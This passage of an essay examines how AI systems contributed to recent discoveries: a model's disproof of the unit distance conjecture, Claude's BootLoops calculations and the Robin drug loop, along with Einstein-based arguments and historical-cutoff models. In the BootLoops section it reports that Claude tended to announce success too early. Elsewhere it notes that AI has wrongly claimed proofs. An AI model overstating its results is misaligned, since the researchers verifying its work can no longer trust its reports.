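Erdős did better by treating a longer distance as the unit. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points that are a columns and b rows apart are at a distance of √(a² + b²). Since 5 = 1² + 2², a point well inside the grid has eight others at a distance of √5. If we shrink the whole grid by a factor of √5, those distances all become 1, and there are about 4n pairs. Some numbers are the sum of two squares in many more ways:

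| Squared distance | Prime factors | Points at that distance from a given point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each new prime doubles the count. But only primes that are one more than a multiple of four have this effect, so Erdős had to use larger and larger ones. Larger primes make the distance longer, and a longer distance needs a bigger grid to contain it. The best choice gives about

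n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The quantity log log n grows extremely slowly, but it does grow, so the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every possible arrangement. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs can't exceed a constant times n^(4/3), which still left a wide gap.

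In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened each step and showed that δ can be 0.014.

The proof starts by treating each point on the grid as a Gaussian integer, which is a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The numbers 5 and 13 are prime among ordinary whole numbers, but among Gaussian integers 5 factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a Gaussian integer at a distance of √65 from the origin. There are four ways to do this, and rotating each result by quarter turns gives the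 16 points in the table.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer systems from algebraic number theory. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions together with solutions of certain equations, such as √5. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify each of its members, so the field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In a field of higher degree, a single prime can break up into many pairs of factors. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

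1. Fix a few primes, and choose a field of degree 2f in which they break up as far as possible. Each prime now provides f pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations, without any need for larger primes.
2. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number in the field. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes. If there are far more combinations than classes, many must share a class, and from these one can construct many numbers whose length is exactly 1.
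3. Treat the field's version of whole numbers, divided by a fixed number, as a regular grid in 2f dimensions, and keep the points inside a region of fixed size. Many pairs of them differ by one of the numbers of length 1.
4. Flatten this grid onto a plane in a way that keeps the points separate and preserves those lengths.

As the degree rises, the number of classes usually grows and the grid becomes sparser, which could cancel the gain. But Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build an endless sequence of fields in which these losses stay under control. With such fields, the number of points n is at most A^f and the number of pairs is at least B^f, where A and B are fixed and B is larger than A. It follows that

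number of pairs ≥ B^f = (A^f)^(log B / log A) ≥ n^(log B / log A).

The exponent log B / log A is greater than 1 and doesn't change as f grows, which is what Erdős had thought impossible.

The new construction beats Erdős's grid only for sets of points far too large to draw. For n = 10^1000, ignoring constant factors, it gives n^1.014 = 10^1014 pairs, or 10^14 for every point, while the grid gives more than 10^1090 pairs. The grid's exponent there is about 1.09, and it falls so slowly that the new construction overtakes the grid only when n has roughly 10^21 digits. After that, the grid's exponent keeps falling towards 1, while the new one stays at 1.014. The conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, so this is enough to refute it.

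### Why mathematicians had missed it

Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI wrote a companion paper with a simpler proof and their own comments. In it, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, try to explain why nobody had found the construction in eighty years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

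- spend a lot of time on the unit distance problem;
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
- think it worth a great deal of effort to extend the grid to other number fields;
- know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that deals with these sequences of fields, to see that existing theorems would finish the job.

Only knowing class field theory is a matter of breadth. The other conditions concern what to attempt and how long to persist.

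Breadth did matter, because the people who knew the problem were mostly not the people who had the knowledge to solve it. Noga Alon, a leading expert on this kind of geometry, believes that everyone in the field had thought about the problem. But the number theorists Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar had not heard of it until they heard of the solution. Nobody had any particular reason to assemble a group like the nine to look for a counterexample, but Wood thinks such a group would have found one in about the time the nine spent studying the model's. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, suspects that specialisation has cost mathematics some good results.

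One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had come close, though, and his experience shows why knowledge wasn't enough. He knew the number theory and had briefly worked on the problem, trying to disprove the conjecture. He looked at changing families of number fields but kept their degree within a fixed limit. He thought of letting the degree grow but found the idea "very scary", because it is hard to keep one's intuition in such calculations and they often come to nothing.

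Will Sawin explains that the easier, natural way to extend Erdős's grid, which is to choose one new field and then use more and more primes as Erdős did, only gives back Erdős's old bound. This happens because the number of useful primes follows nearly the same law in every field. The calculation therefore gives no hint that a different field, or one of higher degree, would do better. The model instead fixed the primes and let the degree of the field grow.

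This matters for the view that a simple loop could make up for whatever a model lacks. A loop like FunSearch's would have had little to guide it here, since one field scores about as well as another until the whole approach changes. OpenAI says it didn't give its model a system for searching through proof strategies or train it specifically for mathematics, so the persistence came from the model's own reasoning.

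Shankar read that reasoning and found that most of it was attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then slowed down and worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Shankar sees evidence of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, and a preference for constructions. Tsimerman thinks AI may have an advantage because it can "play for longer" in difficult territory without feeling overwhelmed.

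Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, proposes a way to measure how hard such a discovery is. Imagine giving experts the shortest hint that would let them reconstruct the proof. If the hint is k bits long and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t.

The first term is there because experts without the hint could try every possible hint of that length. A patient person might try all 1,024 possible ten-bit hints, but there are more than a billion possible thirty-bit hints.

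For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. That is a single bit of information, though Gowers would count it as more because so few people expected it to help, and he had never thought to try it himself. Another hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that all the necessary hints would be fairly short, because most of the ideas were already in print. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related Erdős conjecture would have needed much longer hints.

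If Gowers is right, broad knowledge and ample time work together, because a model that knows the literature needs fewer hints, and a model with enough time can test many of them, including ones that probably won't work. Gowers offers this as speculation. He also expected that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) recounts that six months later Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

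In the unit distance case, people contributed less during the work. OpenAI gave the model the problem as one of a collection of Erdős's questions, and according to the companion paper it produced the proof in one attempt. Litt contrasts this with how mathematicians work, choosing a few questions out of curiosity and trying to understand them deeply. He says the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them. This approach doesn't require judging which problem is ready to be solved, but it does rely on the judgement of whoever wrote the list, and Erdős was unusually good at asking questions.

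The model chose its own intermediate goals, since nobody told it to try a disproof or to abandon one idea for another. But somebody else had supplied the question, as with the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

The discovery also connected fields that were closer together than those in some famous discoveries. Erdős's grid already depended on number theory, and other people had thought of using number fields. A number theorist can see the new proof as a generalisation of the old one, but it is harder to see Darwin's theory of natural selection as a generalisation of Malthus's work on population.

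### Carrying methods between sciences

*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a collection of programs from physics, mathematics and computer science that a language model can run and extend. Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, argues that many quantities scientists only estimate could be calculated exactly, by methods that already exist in fields those scientists don't know.

One of his main examples comes from statistics. To compare two explanations of some data, a statistician can calculate the "evidence" for each. This is the probability that the explanation gave to the data, averaged over all the possible values of whatever it leaves unknown. Suppose that four tosses of a coin come up heads, heads, heads, tails. If the coin's chance of heads, p, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the evidence is

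∫₀¹ p³(1 − p) dp = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

A fair coin would produce that sequence with a probability of 1/16, so the data slightly favour a fair coin. Explanations with many unknowns, such as a family tree of species, lead to much harder integrals, which biologists usually estimate by random sampling. For some kinds of data, these are the same mathematical objects as the integrals that particle physicists use to predict collisions. Physicists have methods for reducing these integrals to simpler ones, and biologists can use the same methods to get an exact fraction instead of an estimate.

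The language model, Anthropic's Claude, plans each calculation, runs the programs and writes new ones if something is missing. It doesn't supply any of the numbers itself. Many of the programs also check their own accuracy, which can matter a great deal. Start with x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −4, and calculate each later number from the two before it:

xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁).

The numbers approach 6, and x₁₀₀ is about 6.000000016. But a computer that keeps 16 digits gives exactly 100 instead, because a tiny rounding error grows about seventeen-fold at each step. The output shows no sign of the error. The BootLoops program tracks the maximum possible error at every step. When it can't guarantee any digits, it increases its precision until it can.

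WATTBA's *Natuurkundige laat AI rekenmethodes tussen vakgebieden uitwisselen*, a Dutch news report, states that Schwartz, 19 colleagues and Claude produced 36 preprints in 18 fields in three months. It also reports that Claude completed 30 calculations in particle physics, half of which nobody had done before.

The results in other sciences bear more directly on distant analogies. One study took the methods that demographers use to calculate people's risk of dying and applied them to every sunspot recorded since 1874. It found that a sunspot's risk of disappearing rises with age, as a person's risk of dying does. If sunspots disappeared purely at random, an old one would be no more likely than a new one to vanish the next day. The analogy matches people to sunspots and deaths to disappearances, and it carries over the relation between age and risk but none of the biology.

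The ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed that chance births, deaths and migration could explain how the mix of tree species in a forest changes, without any differences between the species. In 2005, Rampal Etienne wrote an equation for testing this idea against tree counts, but it took too much computation to use on a large scale. According to *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026), Schwartz prompted Claude to look for problems outside physics, and the search led to Etienne's equation. The team applied it to a forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and found that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than Hubbell's theory allows. They then worked with an ecologist on a better model.

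Claude found links between fields, but people had to ask it to look for them and decide which were worthwhile. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, reports that the links were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in each field steered the work towards questions their colleagues cared about. He and the experts chose the most interesting of about 400 candidate problems.

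Claude knew the literature of ecology and linguistics, and could read what those fields consider important, but it still tended to propose calculations that were possible rather than important. This is probably the best evidence in any of these cases that broad knowledge isn't enough. Battleday and Gershman would call what was missing taste. But the experts seem to have supplied it by giving advice, which doesn't suggest that Claude needed long-term goals of its own.

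Schwartz also had to check the work. *Vibe physics* describes an earlier project in which he guided Claude through a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. It took more than 110 drafts, and he found his own expertise essential for judging whether Claude was right. WATTBA reports that Claude still tended to announce success too early during the BootLoops project, and that Schwartz made it explain its results until he believed them. In unfamiliar fields he found it harder to tell when Claude was too enthusiastic, which was another reason to bring in experts.

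Most of the specialists who have commented on the results worked on them, so it is hard to know how others in their fields will receive the findings. Anthropic also funded the project. The calculations are easier to trust, since other people can rerun the programs, but rerunning them won't show whether ecologists or solar physicists will change what they do because of the results.

Schwartz compares BootLoops to filling in the space between things people already know, rather than pushing the boundaries of knowledge outwards. He thinks this space is enormous and mostly unexplored. Hanson makes much the same argument about pairs of fields. BootLoops provides some worked examples of it, but in every one a person helped decide where to look.

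### A drug for a different eye disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, automated more of the process with Robin, a system of AI agents it announced in May 2025. Some of the agents search the literature and others analyse data. The researchers asked Robin to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common disease that destroys central vision.

The work went round a loop:

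1. Robin read about the disease and proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris.
2. It suggested drugs that might do this, and an experiment to test them on cells.
3. People carried out the experiment in a laboratory.
4. Robin analysed the data. One drug, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, had worked well, so it proposed others, along with a further experiment to find out why.
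5. People tested the new drugs, and ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, did better still.

Doctors in Japan already prescribed ripasudil as eye drops for glaucoma, so Robin moved the drug only a short distance, from one eye disease to another. It made the connection through a chain of causes, much as Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. Robin added to Swanson's method by using the results of one experiment to choose the next.

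*Nature* published the team's account in 2026, and Schwartz describes the laboratory experiments as supporting the drug. Those experiments used cells in a dish, so they can't show whether ripasudil saves anyone's sight. Finding out would take a trial in patients, and the disease usually develops over years.

### Who did what

| Case | Who chose the problem? | Who found the link? | Who persisted? | Who verified the result? |
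|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | Erdős posed it, and OpenAI included it in a collection | The model | The model, in one attempt | OpenAI researchers, then outside mathematicians |
| BootLoops | Schwartz and experts, from about 400 candidates | Mostly Claude, after Schwartz asked it to look | Claude on each calculation, people over the three months | Programs checked the numbers; Schwartz and experts judged what they meant |
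| Robin | FutureHouse researchers chose the disease | Robin | Robin, with people running each experiment | People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the data |

In all three cases the AI system found the link, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do and which Patel had said language models never do. People chose the problem each time, or at least the list of problems, so none of the systems had to determine what was worth years of work.

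These discoveries therefore didn't need general agency in the full sense, but they did need varying amounts of persistence. OpenAI's model had to work through many failed ideas without any sign of progress, whereas Robin could adjust its plan after each set of results. Anyone who holds that broad knowledge is enough has to count this kind of sustained reasoning as part of using knowledge. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that a model with the same knowledge that stopped sooner would not have found the construction.

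Three cases can't show that agency is never necessary. The people who ran these projects chose the problems, so nobody found out what the systems would have done if left to choose. The table also leaves out failures. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Wood points out that one correct proof doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

### The cost of checking

Mathematicians could check the unit distance proof by reading it. Litt, whom OpenAI asked to examine it, soon convinced himself that it was correct. The simplified version takes only a few pages for a reader who knows some graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks checking might have been harder if the argument had been even a bit longer, because people would have been less willing to work through the details. A proof written in a formal language avoids this problem, since a computer can check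 every step.

When answers are easy to check, a model doesn't need good taste or accurate estimates of whether they are right. Someone who can easily recognise a correct proof can give the model a thousand problems, discard nearly everything it produces and keep the few successes.

Outside mathematics, this approach is soon limited by a shortage of experiments. Google's *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026) describes a backlog of untested hypotheses. For example, if a system proposes twenty plausible treatments a day and a laboratory can test one a week, 7,248 of the 7,300 proposals will still be untested at the end of the year. Giving the system more knowledge would make the backlog longer. The laboratory needs a better way to decide which proposals to test first, and the models in the studies by Bao and colleagues and by Gu and Krenn could make that decision only a little better than chance.

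Robin eased the problem by choosing a quick test. Cells in a dish respond much sooner than patients do, so the researchers could rule out weak candidates and give Robin results to learn from. But each quick test answers a substitute for the question people care about, and somebody has to judge how good that substitute is.

Transferring ideas between fields is harder because two fields may use the same words for different things. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a system called BLAZE that keeps a record for every idea it proposes to transfer. The record lists the source field's assumptions, what they correspond to in the target field, where the concepts fail to match, the evidence the target field would require and the result that would make people reject the idea. Experts from both fields have the final say, and a majority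 vote among AI agents can't settle a disagreement between them.

Such a record for the sunspot study might note that a person dies once, at a definite time, while the sun's rotation can carry a sunspot out of sight before it decays. A solar physicist would know to worry about this, and a demographer would recognise it as the problem of people who move away before a study ends and would already have a method for handling it.

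## Whether text can stand in for everyday experience and for a break with accepted theory

A language model could read every book and still miss a discovery that depends on something people feel or do but rarely write about. It might also absorb a mistaken assumption that nearly all those books share. People who doubt that language models can make great discoveries often cite Albert Einstein, because he drew on everyday experience and broke with accepted theory while developing general relativity, his theory of gravity.

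### A man falling from a roof

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity covered only observers who move at a constant speed in a straight line. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked him to write a review of the theory, and Einstein began to wonder how to include acceleration and gravity. It then occurred to him that a man falling off a roof feels no gravity, an idea he later called the happiest thought of his life. If the man lets go of a hammer, it falls beside him, so to him it seems to float.

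This works because gravity accelerates everything equally. An object's inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls it. In Newton's theory

mᵢa = m_g g,

where a is the object's acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal they cancel, and a = g for a hammer and a man alike. Newton's theory gives no reason for them to be equal. Einstein proposed that they are equal because gravity and acceleration are, locally, the same thing.

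He later reversed the thought. He imagined a physicist in a closed box, far from any star, while something pulls the box upwards faster and faster. When she lets go of a ball and a coin, the floor reaches both at the same time. She can't find out by any experiment inside the box whether it is accelerating through space or standing on the earth. Whatever happens in an accelerating box must therefore also happen under gravity.

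One consequence concerns light. A ray takes a time w/c to cross a box of width w, where c is the speed of light, and meanwhile the floor rises. The ray therefore strikes the far wall lower by

½g(w/c)².

In Earth's gravity, light crossing a box three metres wide falls about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a third of the width of a proton, so nobody could have learned from experience that light falls. Einstein inferred it by combining a familiar fact about falling with what he knew about light.

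The everyday part of the discovery was small compared with the work that followed. By 1912 Einstein had a partial theory, but he lacked the mathematics of curved spaces and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. In 1913 they came close to the right equations and then rejected them, because they mistakenly thought the equations would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. It took Einstein two more years to recover. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks, and the last contained the finished equations:

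Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. The finished theory predicted that starlight would bend twice as much as he had calculated in 1911 from a simpler argument.

Einstein told the story of the falling man years after the discovery, as Kekulé did with the story of the snake. But Einstein published the principle that gravity is equivalent to acceleration in a 1907 review, so the date of the principle isn't in doubt.

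### The step that Zahavy thinks models can't take

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses this history to argue that language models could not have invented general relativity. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, relies on three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce explained them with a bag of beans:

| Kind of reasoning | What you know | What you conclude |
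|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans on the table are white | These beans are from the bag |

Abduction is the step from a puzzling fact to an explanation, and it can easily be wrong, since the beans might have come from somewhere else. Zahavy also uses the word for inventing a new rule, such as Einstein's principle. His argument then proceeds by elimination:

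1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Its one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any to reduce.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from premises and the right premises were missing.
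3. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and he managed it by imagining what a falling or accelerating person would feel.
4. Language models have words but no physical sensations to connect them to, so they can't do the same.

Zahavy does think an AI system could have noticed that Newton's gravity clashed with the physics of electromagnetism, and that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have completed the mathematics, including the part that took Einstein and Grossmann years. To help AI arrive at such assumptions itself, he suggests giving it a realistic simulated world to act in, where it could cut the elevator's cable and observe what happens. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences, so the unit distance result doesn't refute him.

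The first step understates how much was wrong with Newton's theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. For that reason, several physicists besides Einstein were looking for a replacement. A contradiction between two theories is also a kind of error, and Hanson has proposed using language models to find such contradictions.

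The third step is the weakest, since it depends on Einstein's description of his own mind. Even if he did imagine the sensation of falling, somebody else might have reached the equivalence principle by asking why inertial and gravitational mass are always equal. Language models can perform abduction in Peirce's ordinary sense. In Demski's story, a model worked out the probable reason a chemist's reaction kept failing. Zahavy's claim is more plausible if it concerns only explanations that contradict what nearly everyone believes.

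Such explanations don't always come from bodily experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument about Max Planck, who in 1900 was trying to explain the radiation from hot objects. He could justify his formula only by assuming that matter exchanges energy in portions of a fixed size,

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a very small constant. Nothing in the physics of the time allowed this, but no one has ever felt a quantum of energy, and Planck had precise measurements to guide him. De Mestral's burrs are the reverse case, since he used practical experience and didn't challenge any theory. A machine might therefore be able to question accepted theory without ever having fallen off anything.

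### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve, and for a given angle of lean θ the radius of the curve has to be

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

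Laboratory work involves similar skills. In the 1970s Harry Collins, the sociologist who later criticised BACON, studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using only published articles. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success. The articles left out some simple details, such as how short a particular wire had to be. Their writers hadn't known that the length mattered.

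A detail like the length of a wire is easy to record once somebody notices it, and a model could then learn it from a notebook or a video. A person or a robot has to practise to get steady hands, but a model may not need them to make a discovery, since people can do the experiments, as they did for Robin. Cases where practical skill affects what a scientist thinks are harder. A technician who has run an instrument for ten years might know from its sound that a strange reading is only a fault. A model that receives the reading without the sound could waste months trying to explain it, or could learn to dismiss strange readings and miss a real effect.

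One reply is that text describes the physical world in great detail. Textbooks explain falling, heat and friction, parachutists describe how falling feels, and engineers write reports on why a bearing overheated. Many leading models now learn from images as well. The facts behind Einstein's thought were also in print, including Galileo's work on falling bodies and precise measurements showing that inertial and gravitational mass are equal.

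Bodily experience can also mislead. A cart stops when you stop pushing it, and a stone lands before a feather, so for centuries people believed that motion requires a constant push and that heavier objects fall faster. They needed experiments and arguments to learn otherwise, and both are easy to write down.

This reply is convincing for the example of the falling man, because anyone can follow the argument from a paragraph of text. It is less convincing for the example of the laser, where the text left out the necessary detail and nobody could have known to ask for it.

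### Training a model that knows nothing later

A model's ability to break with accepted theory is hard to test when its training data includes the theory that replaced it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1907 doesn't reliably help, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recognizing a historical episode can help a language model. It used five episodes in which one explanation kept the accepted theory and another reinterpreted it. In one, Dan Shechtman had found a metal alloy whose atoms seemed to form a pattern thought impossible for crystals, and Linus Pauling insisted that it was several ordinary crystals grown together. A model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the theory.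 It was right 87% of the time when the episodes kept their real names and 48% of the time when they didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

Relativity was the exception, because the model recognised an expression in the formula and chose correctly every time even without the names. The test had only 60 trials per condition and used a modest model. A physicist might also struggle with the anonymous versions.

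At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cutoff would stop the model from recognising the answer. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said that a model that passed would be AGI.

Einstein published his equivalence principle in a 1907 review and first calculated the bending of light by the sun in 1911. The training data for a model trained on everything up to 1911 might therefore already include the step that Zahavy thinks models can't take. The model would still have to find the mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do. A test of the step itself would need training data that stops before the 1907 review.

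Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used an even earlier cutoff. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and looked for signs of quantum mechanics and relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*. He gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light of the same colour frees more electrons but doesn't make them faster, which is puzzling if light is only a wave. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation.

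Most of the model's other answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books. Hla even gave it the elevator thought experiment, so it didn't have to come up with the source of the analogy, but it could not work out what followed. The model is small, though, at 3.29 billion parameters. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of one version, gives that figure and also says that the standard version's training data included some text from after 1900. If the standard version gave the answer about pulses, the idea might have come from that text.

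### Leaks from the future

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The model has 13 billion parameters, and its training text came from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases.

They measured how much later events surprised it. If a model gives a piece of text a probability P, its surprise is

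−log₂P / (length of the text in bytes).

If the model gives a ten-letter word a probability of 1 in 1,024, the word's surprise is one bit per byte. Across nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, surprise rose after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

But talkie has learned some things that it shouldn't have, including details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version had also learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Catalogues can misdate books, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

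Modern knowledge can leak into a model trained on old text through the tools used to prepare the text and train the model. Conventional scanning software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its transcriptions as from human ones. Modern AI transcribes more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold conversations, and they acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits.

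Showing that a model has no leaks is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The test measures a model's surprise at each event and also checks whether the model can recall it, because surprise alone can't rule out leaks. A model that can't recall later events passes only if it can recall earlier ones, since otherwise it may just have poor recall.

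Levine and colleagues suggest asking such models for inventions and discoveries made after their cutoff, including those in Turing's 1936 paper on computation. So far they have reported a more modest test, in which talkie was given example computer programs and had to write new ones. It succeeded only at one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it was given a program that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is much less than inventing the computer, but it shows that talkie can apply the idea of an inverse to a subject absent from its training text.

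### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton explained the ellipses with the force of gravity between the planet and the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the force.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters, and the data came to about 20 billion tokens, none of them text. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system as examples. Its predictions for the remaining points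 were poor.

In a larger test, they had a program search for a formula that fitted the model's answers. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

where m₁ is one of the two masses. This formula doesn't include distance, so moving a planet twice as far from its sun would make no difference to the force. The search program wasn't to blame, because it recovered Newton's law when a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions.

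Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. The models resemble Gick and Holyoak's students, who knew the general's story but didn't use it until they got a hint. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

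Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the transformer's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The network had to learn that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, and it learned such relationships only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

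When Liu and colleagues gave a network ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that it learned to cope with its own errors, it learned to fit ellipses. It represented the force precisely only when they let it see just the last two positions. The reason is that Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)(Δt)².

Here r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is a short interval, and a(t) is the acceleration that the force causes. The last two positions show where the planet is and how it is moving, so the network only has to work out the acceleration. If the network sees a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse instead.

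But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's laws, and they had to know what to look for inside the network, which didn't output the law itself. The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so training that rewards only accurate prediction would favour Kepler's answer over Newton's. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see a similar shift in AI for physics, from early programs that looked for equations to systems such as AlphaFold that predict very well but don't offer a theory.

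Newton also had more than orbits to work with. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as an apple on a tree. The apple falls with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the moon should accelerate towards the earth at 1/3,600 of that, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. That matches its orbit. Newton's law linked astronomy with ordinary falling objects, but the transformer had no data on falling objects. Its failure is good evidence that accurate prediction within one subject isn't enough, but it doesn't show what a model trained on both subjects would do.

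### What small models can show about large ones

The models with historical cutoffs do have some breadth, but they are tiny by current standards. A common estimate of the number of calculations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For talkie this is 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²². GPT-3, from 2020, took about fifteen times as much, and outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are about a thousand times as much. Nobody would have expected a modern model of talkie's size to make a great discovery either.

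To separate the effect of size from that of the cutoff, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. The twin did better on most tests, though on questions of knowledge the gap roughly halved once they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The same comparison would help with Hassabis's test. If the twin can't follow the argument for general relativity after reading it, the older model's failure to invent the theory is no evidence about whether language models can break with accepted theory.

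Researchers could train larger historical models, but the amount of surviving text limits their size. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3, by comparison, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and a cutoff before Einstein's 1907 review would leave even less text. Researchers would also need to teach the model to reason at length, as today's best models do, without using problems or judges that reveal later physics.

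For now, a failure is therefore weak evidence about frontier models. A success would be much stronger evidence, but only if the researchers could show that the answer hadn't leaked into the training data, because a small model trained on poorly scanned books would then have done what Zahavy thinks no language model can do.
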